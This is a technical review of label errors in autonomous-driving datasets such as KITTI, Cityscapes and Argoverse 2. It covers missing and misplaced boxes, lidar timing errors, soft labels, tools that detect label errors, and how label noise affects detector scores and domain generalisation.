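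4. Experts merged duplicate boxes, more people judged the doubtful objects, and software corrected for the judges' tendency to accept whatever class the task suggested.

Marking a point is much quicker than drawing a box, so the first group could concentrate on finding objects. Experts also searched for objects that all three people had missed. On KITTI, checking an image for one class took 3.5 seconds on average, drawing a box took 7.3 seconds, and a set of 11 votes took 18.5 seconds. The whole project took 5,000 hours of work in India, which cost €22,500 at €4.50 an hour.

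The team relabelled all 7,481 KITTI training images and the 500 Cityscapes validation images from scratch. For the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, annotators saw the existing boxes and added the missing ones.

Three experts then checked a sample of images from each dataset for visible objects without a box. The last two columns give the share they found missing.

| | Original boxes | New boxes | Increase | Missing before | Missing after |
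|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 60% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 5% | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 40% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 9% | 18.6% | 9.3% |

Re-annotation raised the number of labeled pedestrians in KITTI from 4,487 to 7,381 and the number of labeled cyclists from 1,627 to 2,312. In Cityscapes, bicycles account for about two thirds of the net increase. Some of these bicycles may already have been covered by the original labels, because Cityscapes sometimes labels a row of bicycles as one group, and the comparison leaves out group labels.

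The new labels are also incomplete. In KITTI, 849 of the original boxes had no counterpart in the new set, and experts judged 594 of them to be correct. Restoring the correct boxes that had a clear class lowered the share of missing objects only from 11.6% to 10.6%.

### What the 60% increase includes

KITTI's annotators marked parts of some images as "don't care" areas, for example where objects were too far from the lidar to label. *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* does not count detections in these areas, or detections below the minimum height, as false positives. The re-annotation covers these areas too, so a distant car there adds to the 60% even though KITTI's annotators left it out on purpose and the benchmark never penalised a detector for finding it.

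Penquitt and colleagues count an object as missing if its new box has an IoU of at most 0.1 with every original box. The count depends heavily on the area, the height of the object and how much the judges agreed. The percentages below are relative to the 39,597 original boxes.

| Objects missing from KITTI | Whole image | Outside "don't care" areas |
|---|---|---|
| Any height, agreement of at least 50% | 22,710 (57.4%) | 6,650 (16.8%) |
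| At least 25 pixels high, agreement of at least 50% | 4,530 (11.4%) | 1,865 (4.7%) |
| At least 40 pixels high, agreement of at least 80% | 961 (2.4%) | 397 (1.0%) |

The team's stricter count of missing objects is 2.4%, which still includes the "don't care" areas. By the same standard, the figure for Cityscapes is 3.6%, so KITTI no longer looks like the less complete dataset. In each dataset, the share of large objects that lack a label must be higher than the reported figure, because the percentages compare large missing objects with original boxes of every size.

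Under the stricter rule, KITTI also has 2,174 misaligned boxes (5.5%) and 479 wrong classes (1.2%). A box counts as misaligned if its highest IoU with any original box is between 0.1 and 0.5. Some of these boxes mark objects that are missing from the original labels. Suppose two pedestrians stand side by side in boxes 40 pixels wide, one 25 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 15 pixels of width and together cover 65, an IoU of 0.23. If the original annotator labelled only one pedestrian, the other counts as misaligned instead of missing. The 2.4% may therefore be too low for people in groups, such as those waiting at a crossing.

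### Which count matters for safety

KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a pedestrian 1.75 m tall appears 40 pixels high at about 32 m and 25 pixels high at 50 m. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 21 m to stop from 50 km/h and 69 m from 100 km/h. At 69 m, the pedestrian appears only 18 pixels high.

The stricter count therefore covers the pedestrians who matter most at city speeds, but it leaves out people a faster car needs to detect. The 60% figure includes them, along with many distant parked cars that will never affect the car's path. Neither count depends on where the object is relative to that path.

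Annotators followed their rules when they left objects in the "don't care" areas unlabelled, so these omissions are not annotator errors. That distinction matters less for safety, since a person in such an area can still step into the road. If a training program treats these areas as background, the detector learns to ignore the people in them.

A count for pedestrians alone is more useful than either overall percentage. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) examined 1,497 KITTI images with 896 labelled pedestrians in an earlier study, *From Label Error Detection to Correction*. Outside the "don't care" areas, they found 228 unlabelled pedestrians at least 25 pixels high, about one for every four labelled. With a minimum height of 40 pixels and 80% agreement among judges, 42 remained, or one for every 21. The gap is still serious because these people are close and most judges recognised them.

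### A correct detection that counts as a mistake

Suppose a test set has ten labelled pedestrians and two equally visible ones that the annotators overlooked, both outside any "don't care" area. Detectors A and B find the same nine labelled pedestrians, but only A also finds the two unlabelled ones. Neither detects anything that isn't there.

| | Precision, original labels | Recall, original labels | Precision, corrected labels | Recall, corrected labels |
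|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 82% | 90% | 100% | 92% |
| Detector B | 100% | 90% | 100% | 75% |

With the original labels, A's two extra detections count as false positives, so B looks like the better detector. A ranks higher once the labels are corrected.

If A gives the two unlabelled people lower confidence scores than the other nine, its AP on the original labels is 0.90, the same as B's. If it gives them higher scores, its AP falls to 0.74. Missing labels therefore lower A's AP most when the overlooked people are the easiest to see.

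### Scores and rankings with the new labels

Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors on both sets of labels, using only new boxes with at least 80% agreement. They averaged AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Three detectors (RT-DETR, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN) had been trained on each dataset's original labels. The other three, which find objects from written class names, had not.

| AP | KITTI, original | KITTI, new | Cityscapes, original | Cityscapes, new |
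|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |
| YOLO-World | 19.9 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 9.3 | 9.6 | 11.6 | 13.8 |

The team concludes that absolute scores depend on the labels while rankings stay largely stable. Scores can fall without much change in the rankings when relabelling adds objects that are hard for every detector. For example, a detector that finds 90 of 100 labelled objects has a recall of 90%, and one that finds 80 has a recall of 80%. If relabelling adds 20 small objects and the detectors find 6 and 4 of them, their recall falls to 80% and 70%, and their order stays the same. The COCO results fit this pattern, as all six detectors scored lower on the new labels, by up to 5.2 points, and only detectors ranked close together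 changed places. On Cityscapes every score rose, probably because the new set leaves out doubtful objects as well as adding missing ones.

KITTI is a clear exception. Grounding DINO moves from fourth place to first, and the three detectors trained on KITTI lose between 39 and 51 points. Small objects missing from the labels can't explain this, because the scores change just as sharply for large objects, where RT-DETR falls from 80.2 to 44.4 and Grounding DINO rises from 36.2 to 67.5.

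A difference in labelling rules is a more likely cause. The researchers had no explicit labelling policy for KITTI, so they wrote their own after inspecting the original labels. The two sets of labels may differ, for example, in whether a box includes the hidden part of a partly covered car. The score also gives each class equal weight, so a different definition of a rare class, such as sitting people, can change it a lot. The number of labels in that class rose from 222 to 1,030.

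Training the three detectors on the new KITTI labels instead raised their AP by 28 to 34 points on the new labels and lowered it by 36 to 44 points on the original ones. Each detector did well under the labeling rules it was trained on, as one would expect from concept shift. Penquitt and colleagues interpret the initial drop as overfitting, but a detector that follows KITTI's rules would also score badly under different ones. On Cityscapes, the same switch in training labels changed AP by at most 1.5 points.

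### Soft labels from human votes

The soft labels in this dataset come from the judges' votes instead of a teacher model. If 8 of 11 judges choose "pedestrian", 2 choose "cyclist" and 1 chooses "can't solve", the object's soft label is 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09. An ordinary label would record only "pedestrian" and omit the disagreement.

Eleven votes give a rough estimate. With 8 votes out of 11, the 95% interval for the share of all possible judges who would choose "pedestrian" runs from about 0.43 to 0.90. The team therefore collected more votes on doubtful objects, up to 44. It also tested whether suggesting a class influenced the judges. In Cityscapes, suggesting a class raised its share of the votes by about 6 percentage points, and the correction removed little of this bias. There was no such bias in KITTI.

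The judges were more hesitant than experts. In a KITTI sample that deliberately included many doubtful objects, experts considered the proposed class clearly correct for 110 objects, but 36 of these had a soft label below 0.75. The stricter count, which uses an 80% threshold, therefore probably leaves out some objects that an expert would find obvious.

To use the votes in scoring, the researchers propose *average similarity* (AS). The program matches predicted boxes to labelled ones by IoU, as usual, and then compares the detector's class probabilities with the soft label. The similarity is 1 minus the largest difference for any class. If the judges are split 0.7 to 0.3 between pedestrian and cyclist and the detector outputs 0.9 and 0.1, the similarity is 0.8. For a prediction that matches no object, the program compares its probabilities with a label of 100% background. It then sorts the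 predictions from most to least certain and calculates

AS = ∫₀¹ S(r) dr

where S(r) is the mean similarity of the predictions up to the point where recall reaches r. This has the same form as AP, with similarity in place of precision.

A detector can have a high AS even if its uncertainty doesn't resemble human uncertainty. On KITTI, Grounding DINO has the highest AS of the six detectors (60.5) because it finds more objects, and YOLOv8 has the lowest (28.5). But for the objects they find, Grounding DINO's probabilities differ from the soft labels by 0.40 on average and YOLOv8's by only 0.065. AS also gives the same weight to uncertainty between a car and a van as to uncertainty between a pedestrian and an empty pavement, although the second is far more important to a planner.

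### Software that looks for label errors

Relabelling every image is expensive, so several teams have built software that selects suspicious labels for people to check. Most of these tools compare a detector's predictions with the labels. A confident detection with no matching label, for example, may indicate an overlooked object.

Researchers have often tested tools for finding label errors on errors they created themselves. In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) altered a fifth of the labels in clear daytime images from BDD100K. They deleted boxes, shifted them, changed their class or moved them to other images. Their tool ranks each suspicious place by its *loss*, the measure of disagreement between prediction and label that training is designed to reduce. In the best test on BDD100K, it ranked a randomly chosen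 error above a randomly chosen false alarm 96% of the time.

On real KITTI labels, 47.5% of the tool's top 200 suggestions contained a label error, but none was a missing object. Most were boxes with nothing visible inside, often because something such as a bus had hidden the object for a few frames. Schubert and colleagues ignored suggestions in "don't care" areas.

*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of simulated and real errors. The team trained a network to find artificial errors in Cityscapes' pixel-by-pixel labels, then applied it to real errors.

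| | Simulated errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the test | 3,106 | 459 |
| Errors found | 2,975 (96%) | 323 (70%) |
| False alarms | 4,423 | 4,568 |
| Precision | 40% | 7% |
| AP | 61.7 | 5.5 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, so precision falls mainly because real errors are rarer. Even if the network had found 96% of the real errors, its precision would have been only about 9%. Simulating too many errors therefore makes a tool look much more efficient than it is. The 70% recall on real errors may also be too high, because the list of 459 errors came from checking the suggestions of this network and one other tool, and it omits any error that both missed.

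The re-annotation of KITTI provides a more complete list of label errors. Its looser set of errors includes the "don't care" areas, where visible cars without labels are common. On this set, the loss-based tool reached an AP of 6.7, while a much simpler method, ranking Grounding DINO's unmatched detections by confidence, reached 59.7. The simpler method found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its suggestions were right. On the stricter set, its precision fell to 20% and its recall to 49%. MetaDetect, which estimates how likely each detection is to be correct, had higher precision on that set (36%) and similar recall (48%).

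The choice of detector can matter more than the ranking method. When Penquitt and colleagues replaced Grounding DINO with Cascade R-CNN, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, the AP of the simple method fell from 59.7 to 20.3. On Cityscapes, whose labels are more complete, the two detectors gave nearly the same AP (23.4 and 23.7). This suggests that Cascade R-CNN had learned KITTI's omissions and so could not detect the missing objects. Cascade R-CNN scored about twice as high as Grounding DINO on KITTI's original labels, so the drop wasn't simply due to a weaker detector.

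People still have to check the suggestions, and hasty checking can make a dataset worse. In the 2025 pedestrian study, Penquitt and colleagues first asked 11 people only whether a box contained a pedestrian. This took 38 seconds of work per box and introduced several hundred errors, more than it removed. Asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing took 57 seconds per box and introduced far fewer errors.

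### What carries over to 3D boxes

KITTI's benchmark for 3D detection also has 7,481 training frames, according to *Object Detection Evaluation*, and its label files list each object's 2D and 3D boxes together. A pedestrian without an entry therefore has neither box, so missing labels affect lidar detectors trained and tested on this data as well as camera detectors.

The percentages don't apply to the 3D labels. The new annotators worked from camera pictures, and a distant cyclist who is visible in a picture may have too few lidar points for a reliable 3D box. Some of the objects missing from the 2D labels would therefore not qualify for a 3D label.

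The soft labels, too, describe doubt about an object's class but not about its position, and doubt about position is a larger problem in 3D. *Labels Are Not Perfect* (2020) points out that annotators have the most trouble placing a 3D box when the object is distant or partly hidden.

2D boxes also can't reveal errors in depth. A 3D box 44 m away that is 10% too large covers almost the same pixels as the correct box at 40 m. Finding such errors requires checking the 3D boxes against the lidar data, as *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) does for moving objects in Argoverse 2 and TruckScenes.

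## Boxes in the wrong place: timing errors in Argoverse 2 and TruckScenes

A 3D box can have the right class and size and still sit a metre away from its car. A spinning lidar takes 100 ms per turn and hits each car at a different moment, but all the boxes from one turn usually share a single timestamp in datasets. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) measures the resulting errors in Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and a private dataset. TruckScenes contains recordings from trucks with six lidars, mostly at high speed on highways, according to *Motion Cues from Image-based Point Tracking for LiDAR Scene Flow Estimation* (2026).

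### Recorded at one moment, labelled for another

Because annotators fit boxes to the lidar points, a box marks where the car was when the laser hit it, which may not be where the car was at the dataset's reference time. The error is the car's speed multiplied by the time difference. In one Argoverse 2 example, the box fits points that the lidar captured 30 ms after the reference time. A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels 0.9 m in 30 ms. If it is 4.5 m long, the label and the car's true position at the reference time overlap by

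IoU = (4.5 − 0.9) / (4.5 + 0.9) = 0.67

At an IoU threshold of 0.7, a perfect detector's box would therefore count as a false positive. The same shift would still leave a 16 m truck with an IoU of 0.89. The shift is also smaller for slower traffic. Wilson and colleagues report that only about 28% of the vehicles in Argoverse 2 are moving, and that these average 7.3 m/s. At that speed, a 30 ms difference shifts the box by 0.22 m.

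The usual correction for the recording car's own motion puts points on parked cars in the right place, but not points on moving cars. Even when another car travels at the same speed as the recording car, so that the distance between them is constant and the raw points are not distorted, the correction itself shifts the points.

With a single lidar, the annotator may not notice a timing error. A 4.5 m car passing 20 m to the side fills about 13 degrees of the lidar's turn, so the laser crosses it in less than 4 ms. The points form a normal outline, but they show where the car was at a different moment from the reference time. Argoverse 2 combines two lidars that face opposite ways as they spin, so they scan each car 50 ms apart. A car moving at 30 m/s therefore appears twice, 1.5 m apart. Justo Miro and colleagues suspect that annotators picked one set of points arbitrarily and ignored when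 the lidar had captured it.

*Lidar with Velocity* (2021) had already distinguished this distortion from the one caused by the recording car's own motion, and corrected the points for it. In *HiMo*, Zhang, Khoche and colleagues (2025) measured it in 100 frames from high-speed Argoverse 2 scenes. Points on moving vehicles were out of place by 0.62 m on average, and estimating each point's motion from successive sweeps reduced this to 0.07 m. *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025), which presents a dataset from several vehicles and roadside sensors, calls the error unavoidable because objects can move in any direction. This is true during recording, though software can estimate the motion afterwards.

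### How the correction works

The method starts from the original boxes, the lidar points with their capture times, and the recording car's positions. It leaves each box's size and height above the road unchanged and corrects its position and heading in four steps:

1. A motion model assumes that the vehicle's turning rate and acceleration stay constant between one box and the next. In a straight line, a vehicle with speed s and acceleration a travels s × Δt + ½ × a × Δt² in a time Δt. The method penalises boxes that depart from this prediction.
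2. The software collects the points in an enlarged box and moves each one to where it would have been at the reference time. A point captured 30 ms late on a car at 30 m/s moves back by 0.9 m.
3. A second penalty favours a tight fit, with as many of the moved points as possible inside the box and close to one of its sides. A much weaker penalty pushes the box away from the recording car, because the lidar sees an object's near side and the software might otherwise fit the far side to those points.
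4. The software adjusts position, heading, speed, turning rate and acceleration together for every box along the object's track, until it finds no better combination.

The last step is necessary because the software moves the points using a speed estimated from boxes that may be misplaced. If every box is 0.9 m too far ahead, the distances between them are still correct, and so is the speed. But suppose the annotator fitted one box to points captured 30 ms late and the next to the other lidar's points, captured 80 ms late. A car at 30 m/s would then seem to travel 4.5 m in 100 ms, a speed of 45 m/s. The motion model penalises such a jump, and the optimisation can remove it by moving the boxes.

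### Errors along the direction of travel

Justo Miro and colleagues corrected ten sequences from each dataset and treated the difference between the original and corrected boxes as the label error. The results cover only objects moving at 3 m/s or more. The spread in the table is three standard deviations.

| | Average speed | Gain in points inside the boxes | Spread along direction of travel | Spread sideways |
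|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 11.1 m/s | 17.5% | 1.36 m | 0.55 m |
| TruckScenes | 13.6 m/s | 30.5% | 2.54 m | 1.19 m |
| Private dataset | 15.6 m/s | 28.0% | 2.17 m | 0.69 m |

The largest errors reached 2.5 m, but most were much smaller. In Argoverse 2, the standard deviation of the errors was about 0.45 m along the direction of travel.

The new boxes contain more points, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because the method favors boxes that contain more of the moved points. The direction of the errors is stronger evidence. In Argoverse 2, the lidars capture points up to 100 ms after the reference time, and the original boxes tend to be too far ahead. In TruckScenes, the capture times run from 50 ms before the reference time to 50 ms after it. The lidars scan the side with most of the traffic in the earlier half, and the original boxes tend to be too far behind. A fault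 in the correction method would be unlikely to produce opposite errors that match the two scanning patterns.

The errors also grow with the object's speed, as we would expect from a timing problem. They don't grow with its distance from the recording car, as they would if sparse points were the main cause. Boxes on nearby vehicles, which usually matter more to the car's next move, are just as likely to be misplaced.

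Timing can't explain the sideways errors in the boxes of vehicles travelling straight ahead. These errors probably come from ordinary imprecision in the labels or from mistakes in the correction. They are largest in TruckScenes, which has boxes only twice a second, so the motion model has to predict half a second ahead. Determining how much of the measured error comes from the correction method would require an independent record of where the vehicles were.

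### VoxelNeXt with shifted labels

To test how errors of this size affect a benchmark, Justo Miro and colleagues randomly shifted the boxes in Argoverse 2's validation set, using the spread they had measured, and scored the trained lidar detector from *VoxelNeXt* (2023) against them. They treated the original labels as correct for this test. They compared the drop in score with VoxelNeXt's lead over the previous best method, a detector called FSD (unrelated to Tesla's FSD).

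| | AP | Average position error | Composite detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD, original labels | 28.2 | – | 22.7 |
| VoxelNeXt, original labels | 30.5 | 0.46 m | 23.0 |
| VoxelNeXt, shifted labels | 26.0 | 0.65 m | 18.7 |

Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* ranks methods by a composite score that combines AP with errors in position, size and heading. VoxelNeXt's AP fell by 4.5 points, about twice its 2.3-point lead over FSD. Justo Miro and colleagues conclude that label errors can change scores by more than the usual gap between leading methods.

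However, they did not rescore FSD. It would probably lose points on the shifted labels too. If it lost the same 4.5 points, VoxelNeXt would still lead by 2.3. The gaps between detectors have also grown since then. HyperAI's *3D Object Detection On Argoverse2* lists a later detector, LION, at 41.5 mAP and VoxelNeXt at 30.7.

The size of the drop is probably exaggerated as well. The measured errors came only from moving objects in the ten Argoverse 2 sequences with the fastest traffic, while most vehicles in the dataset are stationary. Five of the 26 classes in the benchmark are bollards, traffic cones, construction barrels, stop signs and other road signs. These can't have timing errors, but each class counts as much towards mAP as ordinary cars do. The paper mentions no exemption for stationary objects.

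The position errors suggest that there was none. The injected spread corresponds to standard deviations of 0.45 m lengthwise and 0.18 m sideways, or a typical shift of 0.49 m. If this shift is independent of VoxelNeXt's own average error of 0.46 m, the two combine to roughly

√(0.46² + 0.49²) = 0.67 m

which is close to the reported 0.65 m. If the team had shifted only 28% of the boxes, the average would have been about 0.52 m. The calculation is rough, because the benchmark averages errors over classes and ignores detections far from their labels, but it suggests that most of the boxes moved.

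Random errors also affect the score differently from the real ones, because a detector can learn a consistent shift from its training labels but can't predict a random one. If the test labels have the same consistent shift, the score doesn't reveal the error. VoxelNeXt's original 30.5 AP already depends on labels with real timing errors, and the experiment added random errors on top. Correcting the real errors could raise or lower the score, depending on how well the detector had learned them.

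Zhang and colleagues corrected Argoverse 2's labels for a related task, estimating how far each lidar point moves between sweeps. The original labels came from boxes enlarged by a fixed 20 cm, which still missed many points on fast vehicles, so they enlarged the boxes according to each object's speed instead. On moving objects, the average error of three methods then rose from 7.0 to 8.9 cm, from 7.2 to 9.1 cm and from 13.8 to 15.6 cm. The old labels had made all three methods look more accurate than they were, but the ranking of the methods did not change.

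Justo Miro and colleagues also suggest that errors in the training labels could reduce real-world performance by a similar amount. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they changed only the validation labels and left retraining the detector to future work.

### What a full test would need

A full test would correct both the training and validation labels and train several detectors twice, once on the original labels and once on the corrected ones. Scoring every detector on both the original and corrected validation labels would separate the effect of training on corrected labels from the effect of changing the test. The results should be reported separately for stationary, slow and fast objects, since an average could hide a large error on highways.

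Justo Miro and colleagues limited their study to 30 sequences partly because correcting whole datasets would take too long to compute. The *HiMo* software takes about 0.06 seconds per sweep once trained, but it corrects the lidar points and not the boxes, so someone would still have to refit the labels.

Correcting the points may also help the detector directly. Zhang and colleagues gave corrected points to a segmentation network without retraining it. On fast Argoverse 2 scenes, its IoU inside the labelled boxes rose from 80.9% to 81.5% for cars and from 31.4% to 35.4% for larger vehicles. For 3D detection, they show examples from one two-second highway sequence but report no score. With the uncorrected points, the detector drew one box too long and at the wrong angle, and missed another vehicle.

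The test also needs true positions that do not come from lidar labels. For *A Multi-Vehicle Dataset with Camera, LiDAR, and Radar Sensors*, Berthold, Forkel and Maehlisch (2026) recorded seven target vehicles with precise satellite positioning and scanned each one's shape, so every vehicle's position is available at any moment. Researchers could label these recordings in the usual way, apply the correction and check whether the boxes move closer to the true positions. Seven vehicles can't represent ordinary traffic, but they would be enough to reveal a bias in the correction method.

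New datasets can avoid part of the problem. The lidar in *4DLidarOpen* (2026) measures how fast each point is moving towards or away from the sensor. This directly gives most of the speed of a car ahead, but almost none of the speed of a car crossing at a right angle. *CATS-V2V* (2025) calculates a separate time for each object from the capture times of its points, then matches the object to the nearest camera frame. If a dataset stored such a time with every box, the box could stay where the lidar detected the car and still be correct.

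### Effects on gaps and braking

Suppose a detector has learned to place moving vehicles 30 ms ahead of their true positions. An automated car travelling at 30 m/s is 10 m behind a car travelling at a steady 20 m/s, which appears 0.6 m farther away than it is. To avoid a collision, the automated car must lose its closing speed of 10 m/s within the gap:

- With the true gap, it needs to brake at 10² / (2 × 10) = 5.0 m/s².
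- With the estimated gap, it calculates 10² / (2 × 10.6) = 4.7 m/s².

If the vehicle braked at only 4.7 m/s², it would hit the other car at a relative speed of about 2.4 m/s. Recalculating during braking would not help, because each new estimate would contain the same 0.6 m error. The planner needs a safety margin larger than the error.

The direction of the error determines which manoeuvres it makes riskier. A detector that had learned the opposite error, as in TruckScenes, would place the car ahead too close, causing the vehicle to brake early. But it would place oncoming cars, and cars approaching from behind in the next lane, farther away than they are, which could make overtaking or changing lanes look safer than it is. Neither error affects stationary obstacles.

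An inconsistent time difference could also distort speed estimates. If the detector's box followed one lidar's copy of the car in one sweep and the other lidar's copy in the next, a tracker might register the jump as acceleration, which could delay braking. A Kalman filter would smooth out part of this error. Argoverse 2's composite score does not include speed, so it would not measure the error directly.

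## Training on wrong labels and testing in a new domain

A developer may train a network on imperfect labels from one place and then use it in another. Kong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this combination in *Exploring Single Domain Generalization of LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation under Imperfect Labels*. Their benchmark uses lidar segmentation instead of box detection.

### Random errors in lidar labels

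The training data is SemanticKITTI, which has more than 40,000 lidar scans from KITTI's drives, with every point in a scan labeled by class. A program changes each label with a fixed probability to a random wrong class, so a road point is as likely to become "bicycle" as "sidewalk". At 10% noise, about 10,000 of the 100,000 points in a scan have the wrong label.

The trained network is tested on clean labels from SemanticKITTI and, without adaptation, from nuScenes and SemanticPOSS, a dataset of Chinese city streets. The score is the mean IoU over the classes (mIoU). The IoU for a class is the number of points that both the label and the network assign to it, divided by the number that either or both assign to it.

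If the effects of label noise and domain shift were additive, training on noisy labels would give a lower score in the new domain than training on clean labels, by the same number of points as in the training domain. The "if added" columns show the score predicted under this assumption.

| Wrong labels | SemanticKITTI (home) | nuScenes | nuScenes, if added | SemanticPOSS | SemanticPOSS, if added |
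|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.1 | 42.3 | – | 49.1 | – |
| 2% | 55.7 | 35.0 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 46.7 |
| 5% | 54.8 | 36.4 | 39.0 | 44.3 | 45.8 |
| 10% | 33.0 | 21.8 | 17.2 | 22.3 | 24.0 |
| 20% | 28.4 | 16.5 | 12.6 | 18.9 | 19.4 |
| 50% | 10.9 | 7.5 | below 0 | 9.4 | 1.9 |

At 2% and 5% noise, scores in both new domains are lower than predicted. Kong and colleagues call the effect of such low noise marginal, which is fair for the training domain, but 2% noise lowers the score by about 7 points in each new domain. At 10% and 20% noise, the nuScenes score is higher than predicted, partly because a low score has less room to fall. Relative to the score with clean labels, 10% noise lowers the score by 43% in the training domain, 49% on nuScenes and 55% on SemanticPOSS.

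Wrong labels and a new domain seem to make each other's effects worse, but the evidence is not strong. Scores in both new domains are higher at 5% label noise than at 2%, which suggests that scores vary by a couple of points between training runs by chance.

The sudden drop between 5% and 10% label noise comes largely from two classes. At 10% noise, the network still scores 91 on cars in the training domain, but almost zero on road surface and vegetation. Kong and colleagues' own method scores 92 and 83 on those two classes with the same labels. A loss of that size on two of the ten classes lowers the mean by 17.5 points, which is most of the 25 points lost.

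A possible reason is that the training loss gives rare classes extra weight. Suppose a point labelled "bicycle" counts 150 times as much as one labelled "road". With 5% noise, 0.56% of road points are labelled "bicycle", and their combined weight is 0.0056 × 150 = 0.83, against 0.95 for the correctly labelled ones. With 10% noise, the weights are 1.67 and 0.90, so predicting "bicycle" for road points gives a lower loss than predicting "road". The experiment did not test this explanation. If it is right, a network trained without such weights might tolerate 10% noise much better.

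### Why a shift can magnify the damage

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) theorize in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that a network that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, has to rely on details unrelated to the class. Relying on these details does little harm in the training domain, where they vary around their usual values, but a domain shift can change many of them at once.

In the paper's linear model, the sign of a weighted sum of the features decides the class. Suppose 100 irrelevant features each have a weight of 0.02, and a new domain lowers each of them by 0.5. The sum falls by 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1, so every positive example whose sum was between 0 and 1 is now classified as negative.

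The team also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region gave a misleading clue to the class. When label noise was heavy, among networks that fitted all their training labels, those with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy under shift. With clean labels, or when training stopped before the networks had memorised the noise, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher accuracy under shift. The same was true in the Kirkland experiment, even though the student networks learned from imperfect pseudo-labels.

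In other image classification results, label noise does little more harm in a new domain than in the training domains. In *Noise-Aware Generalization*, Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025) trained classifiers on several domains and tested them on a new one. On pictures of everyday objects with 40% label noise, one method lost 26% of its accuracy in the training domains and 25% in the new one. On wildlife photographs, the losses were 35% and 40%.

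### DuNe's two views

Kong and colleagues' method, DuNe, trains on two versions of each scan:

1. The *weak view* keeps the original scan. For the *strong view*, a program swaps in part of another scan and pastes in rotated objects from it.
2. The program makes a sparser copy of each view by deleting a row of points, as if a lidar beam had failed.
3. The network processes all the copies, and the loss penalises differences between its internal features for the weak and strong views, and for the full and sparse copies of the weak view.
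4. The classes that the network predicts for a point in the different copies become its candidate labels. Training favours these candidates and lowers the probability of every other class, which limits the influence of a wrong label.

| mIoU | SemanticKITTI | nuScenes | SemanticPOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean labels | 58.1 | 42.3 | 49.1 |
| Ordinary training, 10% noise | 33.0 | 21.8 | 22.3 |
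| Scan mixing only, 10% noise | 44.1 | 33.5 | 43.9 |
| Candidate labels only, 10% noise | 52.1 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| DuNe, 10% noise | 56.9 | 42.3 | 52.6 |
| DuNe, 50% noise | 52.4 | 37.2 | 43.1 |

DuNe trained with 10% label noise scores higher on SemanticPOSS than ordinary training does with clean labels, so some of its advantage must come from better generalisation rather than resistance to noise. Scan mixing alone nearly doubles the SemanticPOSS score. Comparing DuNe trained on noisy labels with DuNe trained on clean labels would be a fairer measure of noise resistance.

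DuNe also uses the strong view's predictions at 10% and 20% noise but switches to the weak view at 50%, where the strong view fails. A developer would need a rough idea of the noise rate to choose between the views. A serious gap for bicycles is not visible in the average: at 10% noise, DuNe's bicycle IoU is 0.6 in the training domain and 0.1 on nuScenes.

### Missing, extra, shifted and misclassified boxes

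Labels for object detection can be wrong in more ways than labels for segmentation. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (Chadwick and Newman, 2019), an early driving study, added errors to KITTI's 2D boxes and measured AP for cars. *Universal Noise Annotation* (Ryoo, Jo and colleagues, 2023) did the same with everyday photographs from COCO.

| AP after training on | KITTI cars, 25% noise | KITTI cars, 50% noise | COCO, 20% noise |
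|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 62.9 | 62.9 | 37.4 |
| Wrong classes | 50.6 | 38.5 | 35.0 |
| Shifted or resized boxes | 57.7 | 50.2 | 35.4 |
| Missing boxes | 59.3 | 51.8 | 36.1 |
| Extra boxes | 56.0 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Several types together | 45.7 | 31.7 | 26.6 |

Both detectors tolerate randomly missing boxes surprisingly well. Deleting half of KITTI's boxes lowers performance by 11 points. Wrong classes do more damage than any other single type of error, but Chadwick and Newman corrupted every class label in an affected image, so the error types were not tested at equal severity. In a newer test on KITTI, *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* reports that wrong classes and inaccurate boxes do comparable harm.

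Together, the four types of label noise lower the COCO score by 10.8 points, although their separate losses add up to only 6.6. Ryoo and colleagues conclude that the types reinforce one another at high noise. The total noise in the combined test is also much higher than 20%. If wrong classes, shifts and omissions each affect a fifth of the objects independently, only 0.8³, or 51%, keep a fully correct label.

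In *Are Dense Labels Always Necessary for 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud?*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case for 3D boxes by keeping one randomly chosen label per lidar scan. This left 20% of the labels in KITTI and about 2% in Waymo. The table gives results for PV-RCNN on KITTI and for its successor, PV-RCNN++, on Waymo. The last column gives results with the team's remedy, SS3D++.

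| 3D AP | All labels | One label per scan | One label per scan, with SS3D++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars | 84.4 | 64.7 | 84.4 |
| KITTI, pedestrians | 54.8 | 49.9 | 54.4 |
| KITTI, cyclists | 70.4 | 61.3 | 76.2 |
| Waymo, vehicles | 77.8 | 30.0 | 65.7 |
| Waymo, pedestrians | 78.0 | 12.3 | 53.6 |
| Waymo, cyclists | 71.8 | 43.7 | 59.8 |

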